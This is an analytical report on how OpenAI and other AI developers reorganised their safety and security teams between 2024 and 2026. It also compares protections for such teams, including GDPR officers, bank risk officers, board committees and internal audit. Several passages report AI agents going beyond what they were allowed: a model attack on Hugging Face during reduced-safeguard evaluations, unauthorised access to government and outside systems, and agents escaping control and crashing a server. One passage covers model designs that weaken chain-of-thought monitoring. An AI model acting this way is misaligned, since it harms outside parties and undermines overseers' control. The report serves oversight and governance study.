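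When Stamos left in August, Facebook said it would not appoint another chief security officer because it had embedded its security specialists in product and engineering teams to deal better with new threats.

Both accounts can be true, since executives may have had a sound reason for moving engineers closer to the products and also have welcomed the chance to reduce a critic's power. Facebook transferred staff to other divisions, so the fall from 120 people to three does not mean that it cut 117 security posts. The clearer loss was a security chief who could speak for all of them. A dispute over what to disclose about a foreign influence campaign extends beyond any one product, so an engineer embedded in a product team would have less standing to take it to the chief executive. Facebook could have kept a chief to set the specialists' pay and hear their objections while they worked in product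 teams. Its decision not to is consistent with the employees' account, but executives may have thought the post unnecessary. Outsiders faced a similar choice of explanations when AI developers later dissolved their central safety teams.

### The US government's AI testing centre

Moving a team closer to power can bring it both resources and interference. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, November 2026) described such a move at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Because the center is a government body with no product to launch, pressure on its findings would more likely come from politicians than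 from a head of product.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so even a modest increase could pay for many more tests.

The centre had problems before this request. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of the centre's parent institute to serve as acting director as well. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress was already asking why. If the request was as recent as the Associated Press suggests, it probably did not cause the halt in publishing, though it could prolong it.

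An informal reporting line also makes the centre's duties less clear. Staff may not know whether the White House office expects to read a finding, comment on it or approve it, and outsiders have no written rule to judge what happens against. An acting director with another full-time job is not in a strong position to insist on a written rule. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The centre's next budget will show whether the defenders' hope was justified. The critics' fear is harder to test, because if the centre never publishes a report, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone suppressed it.

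## Changes of safety and security leadership at AI developers

OpenAI's changes to its safety teams are unusually well documented. Between May 2024 and October 2026, the company dissolved or split several of these teams, one of which had three heads in that period. It also placed its safety staff under a research executive and dismissed three safety researchers. In July 2026, its models attacked Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November and called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

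The dates support only part of the critics' case. The change that drew the most attention, the merger of safety and research in July 2026, came too late to have contributed much to the attack. Less noticed changes in March and April came early enough to have contributed, but this does not show that they did. After the merger, OpenAI held back a model on safety grounds, so safety findings could still stop a release.

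Much of this record comes from former employees, unnamed sources and OpenAI's statements. People who resign in protest have more reason to write about leaving than people who leave satisfied, and OpenAI has reason to protect its expected stock-market listing.

| Date | Change at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The leaders of the Superalignment team resign and OpenAI dissolves it |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves the first head of Preparedness to other work |
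| October 2024 | The leader of AGI Readiness resigns and OpenAI redeploys the team |
| April 2025 | The second head of Preparedness leaves the team |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment and hires a third head of Preparedness |
| March 2026 | Altman hands safety to the chief research officer and security to the president |
| July 2026 | Safety merges with research, the head of safety systems resigns, and OpenAI distributes Preparedness's work |
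| August 2026 | The head of ethics leaves |
| October 2026 | The safety transparency lead resigns, and three dismissed researchers write to OpenAI's oversight bodies |

### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

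The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years, but none of what it bought later. At a fast-growing company, the safety team's share can shrink quickly even if the company keeps such a pledge. For example, if a developer with 100,000 chips gives its safety team 20,000 and triples its total every year, it will have 2.7 million chips after three years, and the team's share will have fallen from 20% to 0.7%. A pledge spread over four years also lets managers delay most of the allocation without clearly breaking the pledge.

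Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned shortly afterwards. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint that safety culture had lost out to products. Leike also wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. The Verge noted that he made these statements after *Wired* had reported the end of the team. OpenAI distributed the team's work among other parts of the company.

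By Leike's account, the team was already short of resources in the months before he left, so its problems at least partly caused the resignations. He was well placed to know, but he was also a party to the dispute, and other teams at the company may have been short of chips too.

Other safety staff left OpenAI that year. Fortune (2024) reported in August that, by former employee Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the work people do, had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing safe systems and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.

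Ordinary turnover doesn't easily explain the loss of 14 of the 30 people. Even if 40% of AI researchers left their jobs each year, far more than the 15% of CISOs who changed employers in IANS's survey, only about nine of the 30 would have left in eight months. But colleagues who work closely together often leave together, and some of the 14 may have moved to other work inside OpenAI.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

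Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, a smaller team that had less to do with testing models and advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. When he left in October 2024, the team's economic research moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage did not say where the rest of the team would go, and that he was among the people at OpenAI who had faced problems over research they wanted to publish.

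OpenAI had announced the Mission Alignment team a month earlier, led by Joshua Achiam, to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team, moved its seven employees to other teams and given Achiam the title of chief futurist, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Achiam resigned in July.

Mission Alignment and Superalignment had quite different tasks, although Gizmodo described Mission Alignment as Superalignment's apparent successor, which would make its closure look like the second closure of the same team. Superalignment did technical research that needed large numbers of chips. Mission Alignment had seven people promoting a mission, who could be influential without running tests. Losing them would matter mainly if they had been able to question decisions that nobody else questioned.

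### Three heads of Preparedness

Preparedness, the OpenAI team that assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, had the least stable leadership. OpenAI created the team in 2023 under Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, and moved him to a job working on AI reasoning in mid-2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the team in the spring of 2025. OpenAI then said it had spread the preparedness work across several teams. The Safety Advisory Group continued under Sandhini Agarwal.

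The position of head was vacant until February 2026, when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had spent about nine months at Anthropic. OpenAI had advertised the job with a salary of $550,000 plus equity. According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, Altman called Scandinaro by far the best candidate he had met, and said that he would "sleep better tonight" and looked forward to working with him "very closely". TNW reported that Scandinaro had a narrower role by August.

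Madry and Candela each led the team in its full form for about nine months, and Scandinaro for about six. The team had no head for roughly ten of the 33 months between October 2023 and July 2026. By comparison, the median state CISO in 2024 had been in post for 23 months. A head who stays nine months can see only a few model releases through from planning to launch.

Some of this instability may have mattered less than it seems, because the written framework outlasted all three heads and staff in other teams kept testing. OpenAI also rotates the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group, with one-year terms intended to combine continuity with fresh views. A planned handover avoids much of the disruption caused by an unexpected vacancy.

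Altman's support is harder to assess. In March, the month after he praised Scandinaro, he gave up direct oversight of safety. He may have kept backing the new head informally, but he no longer managed the people between them. Peiter Zatko had also joined Twitter because its chief executive was personally enthusiastic about him, but he ended up getting little of that executive's time.

### The July merger

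Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. In 2024 he became head of safety systems, succeeding Lilian Weng, who left to help found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. His work covered training models to behave safely and testing them for dangerous abilities. In the week of 6 July 2026 he told staff that he was leaving.

His announcement followed the reorganisation that put all the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under her. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, presented the merger as a way to involve safety staff earlier. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

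Critics objected mainly to the reporting line. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, by aidatumpoint, pointed out that Glaese reports to Chen, so a safety team that wants to delay a model has to convince two research executives before anyone outside research hears the case. But as head of alignment, Glaese was already responsible for making models do what people intend, and she may understand a safety finding better than a chief executive would.

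Chen also helps decide which teams get chips. In a September interview reported in Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said allocating computing power was the company's hardest problem. He said he left decisions about research computing to "Mark or Jakob", apparently Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. If Chen refused a safety team the chips for a test, the team would have to appeal to Pachocki, whose researchers want the same chips.

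The order of events suggests that the merger prompted Heidecke's resignation, but his job may have ended up smaller or he may have planned to leave anyway. Other parts of the company also lost leaders. Fortune (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) named at least 11 senior people who left between April and August, including the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and the head of OpenAI's video app. Four of the 11 had worked on safety, alignment or ethics: Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Whether that is disproportionate depends on what share of OpenAI's senior staff did such work.

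An unnamed source told Axios that people viewed the departures as a long-overdue clearing out of weak leaders. Brockman gave a milder explanation, saying that the exits were not "atypical" and that OpenAI's prominence drew unusual attention to each of them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says Hugging Face Incident Was A Window*. Both remarks concern the whole company, and neither is evidence of how well the safety leaders had done their jobs. Tom's Guide warned against assuming, without evidence linking their decisions, that the safety leaders had left over a shared disagreement.

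The security team kept the same reporting line in July, but its position may have changed more than the safety team's. It had been under Brockman since March. In April he also took on product responsibilities while Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, was on medical leave. He kept them permanently when she stepped down in July, and PYMNTS, citing CNBC, reported that they included OpenAI's "most important and profitable projects". The executive overseeing security therefore had an interest in protecting his own product launches.

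### What the dates rule out

*OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reported the merger in *Wired* on the evening of 10 July, and the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Chen had informed staff somewhat earlier, but new managers seldom change a test environment, a budget or anyone's priorities in their first few days. Heidecke was not due to leave until the end of the month. The *Financial Times* also put the break-up of Preparedness at the end of July, after the attack, so the break-up can't have caused it.

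Pressure to release models quickly, which predated the merger, could have led to both the merger and the weak precautions. The two would then have occurred close together without either causing the other. Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and WIRED noted that the company launched GPT-5.6 in the week Heidecke announced his exit. Staff who are preparing a launch have less time to check a test environment.

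The March change in reporting lines, almost four months before the attack, may also have been a cause. To show that it was, an investigator would need to find a particular decision that went differently because of it, such as a request for stronger isolation that Altman would have granted but his deputies turned down. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards during cybersecurity evaluations. Knowing who approved that arrangement, and whether anyone in safety or security objected, would be more useful than knowing who reported to whom.

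California's lawsuit may make such records public, as the government's case against X did through testimony about Twitter's security programme. The complaint alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, before the merger. It also says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. If many of the 80 incidents occurred before March, the change of reporting lines that month would explain little. If nearly all came later, the change would be a more plausible cause, although more capable models and more frequent tests could produce the same pattern.

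OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This defence is partly right. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the attack and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Meta reported an incident in August. Neither company had just merged safety and research as OpenAI had, so a shared cause, such as models improving faster than the environments used to test them, is more plausible than one specific to OpenAI's organisational structure. But if security teams have too little influence at all these companies, that could also be a shared cause.

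The attack followed a string of departures, but this is also weak evidence that they contributed to it. In 19 of the 30 months from May 2024 to October 2026, at least one change in the table above had occurred that month or in the previous two. If the attack had happened in a randomly chosen month from that period, there would have been a 63% chance of finding a recent change.

### The dispute over Preparedness

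In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. Both described much the same arrangement, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. TNW noted that the newspaper had not withdrawn its story after the denial. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

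The disagreement is over whether several leaders under one boss still form a team. They do if Jain regularly brings them together, compares their results and has time to notice a danger that spans two subjects. But she is also responsible for the rest of safety systems, whereas in July Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that Preparedness still had a separate head with no other job. In August, OpenAI's spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". If she had the post permanently by then, the vacancy lasted about six weeks, whereas some states take six months or more to replace a CISO.

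OpenAI similarly spread safety work across teams in spring 2025, but by the end of the year it was looking for a single head again. This suggests that executives had found some drawback in managing without one, though they may have been responding to outside criticism from former staff and plaintiffs in several lawsuits, who were accusing the company of neglecting safety.

The OpenAI staff who train models to behave as intended were also in the middle of a reorganisation that summer, which *Wired* called messy, according to Axios. NNSA's experience suggests that such a transition can leave duties without a clear owner for months. The reorganisation coincided with the investigation of the attack, when the company most needed to know who was responsible for what.

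### Three dismissals

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety and alignment. All three had helped write a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which researchers can read to see what the model is planning. Over the summer the three had been worried about new designs that would write out less of this reasoning.

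On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique of this kind. Pachocki called the report confused, and the company began looking for the source of the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside the company. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

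OpenAI says that Korbak, Wang and Balesni violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They deny leaking to The Information, as does Greenblatt. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that was investigating the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI was still working out its rules for such contacts. Balesni says that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared.

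OpenAI told Wang, whose case had little to do with these chats, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had the access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Written evidence of OpenAI's rules could settle part of the disagreement. OpenAI's case is stronger if it had a written rule against discussing such matters on Signal, the messaging app the researchers used, and had told staff about it before these chats. The researchers' case is stronger if the rule came later, or if managers knew of similar chats and ignored them. According to the letter, conduct that was normal one month led to dismissal the next.

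The episode also shows that safety and security work can conflict even when both teams are doing their jobs. A security team's basic tasks include keeping model designs secret, and a leak investigator would look for self-deleting chats with outsiders. The safety researchers wanted several companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor, which they could not negotiate without talking to outsiders. If the investigators belonged to the security organisation under Brockman, Altman was the lowest-ranking executive with authority over both sides.

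Glaese had faced a related conflict over METR's inquiry. She wanted to ensure that outside groups could not see OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to it. An executive responsible only for safety might have pushed for a broader one. The limits did not protect the company from embarrassment, because METR's report still caused widespread public alarm.

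The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI named METR among its assessors in November, ITPro reported.

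Their other fear, that colleagues would stop speaking up, is harder to check. Korbak says that former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns. After dismissals, a company can lose far more information from the staff who remain than from those it dismissed. Suppose that 60 safety researchers each raise two serious concerns a year. If the company dismisses three of them, it loses six concerns a year. If the other 57 then withhold one concern in four, it loses about 28 more. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal, because the remaining staff know only that three colleagues are gone and that nobody has publicly explained which act was grounds for dismissal.

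### Robinson's resignation and Madry's return

David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He was OpenAI's safety transparency lead and did not run the safety teams, though some headlines called him a safety leader. He was responsible for the safety reports that OpenAI published with 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had spent three and a half years at the company and was well placed to know what each team had managed to test before the deadline.

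In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. According to Tom's Hardware, his main objection is to releasing models and fixing problems as they emerge, which he thinks guarantees failures. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

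Robinson blames the company's culture, not a missing rule or a bad reporting line. If he is right, undoing the merger would help little, because executives with the same priorities would still oversee the separate team. He also said that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but that the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible. His essay is the opinion of one well-informed employee and does not compare OpenAI with other companies, though he gave up his influence inside OpenAI to publish it.

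Later in October, Madry returned to OpenAI, which he had left in May to work on how AI could transform the economy. He said that the safety of increasingly capable models had to become a central priority, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Pachocki had asked him to come back and help judge how fast the company should advance.

Madry could become a sponsor for the safety teams outside their reporting line, since he works with the chief scientist and they report to the chief research officer. He led the team that first applied the framework, so he knows it well, and he has the attention of Pachocki and Altman. But they described the questions he would work on and the skills he would bring, and did not mention any powers he would have. If a dispute with Chen over a release date went against the safety teams, Madry's influence would depend on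 whether Pachocki and Altman still wanted his advice.

### Models that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's pauses after the merger suggest that a safety team under research can still stop work. After the attack, the company paused some work in which advanced models could run code or reach the internet. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that on 7 August it paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls. Later that month, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was still on hold. Brockman described the slowdown as a very painful readjustment.

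In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before its release to customers. Delaying a flagship model shortly before an expected stock-market listing is expensive, so the pause and the delay were serious measures.

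The evidence is still weaker than it appears, partly because all these pauses came in the months after an attack that drew worldwide attention, while regulators were asking questions. Woods would expect managers to listen to safety staff at such a time. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most informative case because OpenAI held it back before it could harm customers. A similar decision in 2028, after two quiet years, would be stronger evidence about the merged structure.

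The pauses would be strong evidence for the merger if the evaluators requested them and Chen supported the evaluators over the objections of his own researchers. If Altman and the board instead ordered the pauses after the lawyers warned them, the safety teams' place on the organization chart hardly mattered. OpenAI's published account does not establish which explanation is correct.

Outsiders also see only the delays that happened. If three releases were delayed, the public would hear of three delays whether safety staff had asked for three or ten. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how many times its safety teams recommended a delay and how often executives agreed, without revealing what the tests had found.

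Robinson's criticism is consistent with the pauses. A company that reacts to failures instead of preventing them would slow down sharply after something went wrong, as OpenAI did.

### Other developers

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026. This changed what its teams could do, but not necessarily who led them or whom they reported to. The total doesn't show how many engineers went to each field. If most went to reliability, which mainly means keeping the service running, the security team gained few. Engineers new to security also need training from the existing team, so the transfer may have slowed that team at first. The change will have lasted if the engineers are still in these roles after the next big launch.

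Anthropic has also lost safety-minded staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, resigned publicly in September, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His warning was about the whole industry, so it is poor evidence of how Anthropic organises its safety work.

Fortune mentioned in August 2026 that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. If his successor treats the safety teams differently, this would probably show in the next year's allocation of chips and testing time, well before any change to the organization chart.

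Earlier closures at large technology companies mostly involved ethics teams, which focused more on problems such as bias in AI systems than on catastrophic risks. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, a leader of its Ethical AI team, in 2021, a few months after her co-leader, Timnit Gebru, left in a dispute over a research paper. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in 2023 as part of much wider job cuts but kept a separate office that set its rules for responsible AI. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team the same year and moved most of the members to groups building generative AI. OpenAI later argued for a similar change, to bring safety closer to development.

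The nearest precedent for xAI is the takeover of Twitter by Elon Musk, who also runs xAI. The comparison is loose because he bought Twitter to change it, whereas he founded xAI and chose its first staff.

Safety staff often move from one developer to another, so the next company can benefit from the expertise the first one loses. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Scandinaro went the other way two years later. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. For the industry as a whole, a single move is therefore less worrying than experienced people leaving the field, or the developer with the most dangerous model having too few of them. A move still loses some expertise, because knowledge of one company's systems is of limited use at another.

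There are too few AI developers for comparisons between them to show soon which structure works best. Suppose that two of five developers place their safety teams under research, and that exactly those two have a serious accident. If the two accidents had struck at random, the same match would still occur one time in ten. Histories of individual decisions, including who asked for a delay, who refused it and what happened next, are likely to be more informative than such comparisons.

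## Arrangements that protect a team from such changes

Laws that protect people in similar jobs mostly stop an employer from dismissing someone for doing the job. They would have prevented little of what happened to OpenAI's safety teams, because several heads resigned or moved to other work and the company merged or split the teams. Board committees, auditors and outside assessors can respond to more kinds of change, but only if they find out about the change. Neither OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware nor the AI safety laws of California and New York stop a developer from moving or splitting its safety team.

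### Data protection officers and chief risk officers

Many organisations in the European Union must have a data protection officer, who checks whether they handle personal data lawfully. Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids an organisation to dismiss or penalise the officer for performing their tasks, or to instruct them on how to do so. It also requires that the officer report directly to the highest level of management. Article 38(2) requires the organisation to provide the resources the officer needs.

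This rule would help a safety team most when a new executive takes charge of it. The executive could not tell the head of safety to call six failures in 50 attempts "occasional", or dismiss her for refusing. But he could dismiss her and give another reason, as Twitter did when it dismissed Peiter Zatko and blamed his leadership. A court would then have to work out the real reason, probably long after she had lost her job.

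A company can also cite a reorganisation as its reason for dismissing someone. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying that it was restructuring and outsourcing the work. German courts held the dismissal invalid because German law, which is stricter than the GDPR, allows a company to dismiss such an officer only for a serious cause, and restructuring did not count as one. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could keep its stricter rule as long as it did not protect officers who were no longer fit for the job. The rule protects only the officer, so under a similar rule for a head of safety, a company could keep her in her post and still move her staff to the product groups.

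The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, says in its 2015 principles on corporate governance that a bank's board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer (CRO) and any other change to the post. The board or committee should also review the CRO's pay and budget. A bank that removes its CRO should announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

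These principles don't require anyone to prove a motive, and they cover more than dismissal. If a developer followed them, the chief executive would need the board's consent to put the head of safety under the head of research. Outsiders would also learn from the announcement whether a head had resigned or been pushed out, which is often unclear at AI developers. However, the directors may side with the chief executive, as Twitter's might have done. A chief executive can also avoid the vote by making the job so unpleasant that its holder resigns. The private discussion with a supervisor is probably the strongest part of the arrangement, but US developers have no supervisor with comparable powers.

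### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by its original nonprofit. California and Delaware supervise charities, so their attorneys general could have opposed the change, but they obtained commitments from OpenAI instead. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

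These powers are much harder to withdraw than a chief executive's goodwill. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and the nonprofit must give notice before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. If the evaluation lead's finding reached the committee after any of the four changes, the committee could still delay the release, whoever her manager was.

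The committee protects the finding but not the team. The memorandum does not mention who leads OpenAI's safety teams, whom they report to or who may dismiss them. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That phrase normally refers to boards and voting rights, so it probably did not cover the merger of safety and research.

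Opinions differed on how much the committee would do. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected it to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business.

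Later testimony partly answers Weissman. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more data had caused other delays and that it had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance and calls it encouraging. But the public does not know which models were delayed or why, so it is hard to say whether the committee prevented any harm.

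The review raises a greater concern about what the committee is told. OpenAI's agents began communicating on an internal message board on 12 May 2026. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of these events in time. The committee's chair has a right to whatever the company's board receives, but this doesn't help if the staff who handle a warning never send it to the board.

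Even a well-informed committee needs staff to study the information it receives. Its members are part-time directors, and the review found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff for overseeing the company. The agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending half a minute on each would take one person about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks.

The memorandum contains a remedy that OpenAI does not appear to have used for this purpose. The company must provide the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement between them. But nearly all of that board's directors also sit on the company's board, so mostly the same people would be making and receiving the demand. OpenAI promised that within a year of the restructuring at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the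 nonprofit's board. By September 2026, with about a month left, it had not named one.

California's lawsuit names the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company, which gives the directors a stronger reason to be attentive. The two claims that IBTimes UK describes rest on unfair-competition and nuisance law, so a ruling on them might not settle what the committee's approval right covers.

### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

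Anthropic has given a named executive, the responsible scaling officer, the job of making sure the company follows its policy on dangerous models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024.

Stelling and colleagues describe the officer's duties under the policy that Anthropic replaced in 2026. The officer approved relevant decisions to train or release a model, oversaw how the company carried out the policy, and had to ensure that the work had enough resources. Staff could report violations to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer's conduct could go to the board. The chief executive and the officer also had to share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company.

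Making one executive responsible for the whole safety policy can keep a safety team's work going after a reorganisation. If Anthropic split such a team among product groups, this officer would still be responsible for the policy and would have grounds to ask who now tested for biological dangers. The officer could also defend the team's share of chips against a new executive. But the team loses these advantages when the officer leaves, and the duties listed by Stelling and colleagues include no protection from dismissal.

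A co-founder in the post can reach the chief executive at any time, and colleagues would hesitate to ignore him. But this one is also chief science officer, so he has an interest in the success of the company's research. Under the GDPR, data protection officers may not hold a second job that creates a conflict of interest. In 2023 the Court of Justice explained that this rules out a job in which the officer decides why and how the organisation uses personal data. By the same logic, the executive who approves a model for training should not be among those who want it trained. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

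The officer's power also depends on the policy. Version 3, which Anthropic released in 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. An officer who wants a pause can no longer cite that commitment and has to persuade the chief executive on the merits.

### Internal audit

Schuett argues that AI developers should have internal auditors who report to the board. He expects that they could find risk controls that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. For instance, if a new president lent the safety team's reserve of chips to the research group, an auditor could discover this and tell the board even if the head of safety was afraid to.

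Schuett also lists three limits: audits slow a company down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise practices that don't work. The experiment in which auditors softened their warnings to the audit committee suggests a fourth limit, that a direct line to the board does not guarantee a frank report.

An auditor cannot prevent any of the four changes but could detect the damage from all of them. How soon depends on the design. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three subjects that auditors might examine:

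- the model itself, including its dangerous abilities and whether its filters work
- the systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of model weights
- the way the company makes decisions, including release approvals, the escalation of warnings and the power to override them

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger but are expensive, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and would be the most useful for a team whose position has changed. The auditor could check whether the safety team's findings reached executives unaltered and whether someone was still responsible for each of the team's old duties.

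The results of such an audit may go out of date sooner than Gomez and colleagues expect. They argue that the results will stay valid for a long time because governance structures "change infrequently", but OpenAI's safety teams worked under the arrangement of March 2026 for about four months before the July merger. An annual audit on a random date would have had roughly a one in three chance of examining that arrangement. If a company audits reporting lines once a year, a change goes unexamined for six months on average. One or two major models would come out in that time, since Gomez and colleagues put the interval between them at about 110 days. Quarterly audits would cut the average delay to six or seven weeks, and requiring an audit after every reorganisation would cut it further.

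The company also has to choose who does the audit. Its own employees know the business, but managers may influence them. An outside firm is more independent but increases the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists and gives each of them only the access the task requires. Leaks are less of a concern in an audit of a reorganisation, because the auditor would rely mainly on organisation charts, internal reports and interviews, and would seldom need the model's code or weights.

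### What twelve developers had put in writing

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers in 2025 and found that few mentioned such arrangements. The table shows the scores for six developers, including the highest score in each column.

| Developer | Risk committee of the board | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | Not stated |
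| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |

The scores cover only written commitments, so OpenAI could earn 90% for a committee that may have no staff of its own. Anthropic earned 75% for roughly annual reviews of whether it followed its procedures, which would not show whether the procedures worked. All twelve developers scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

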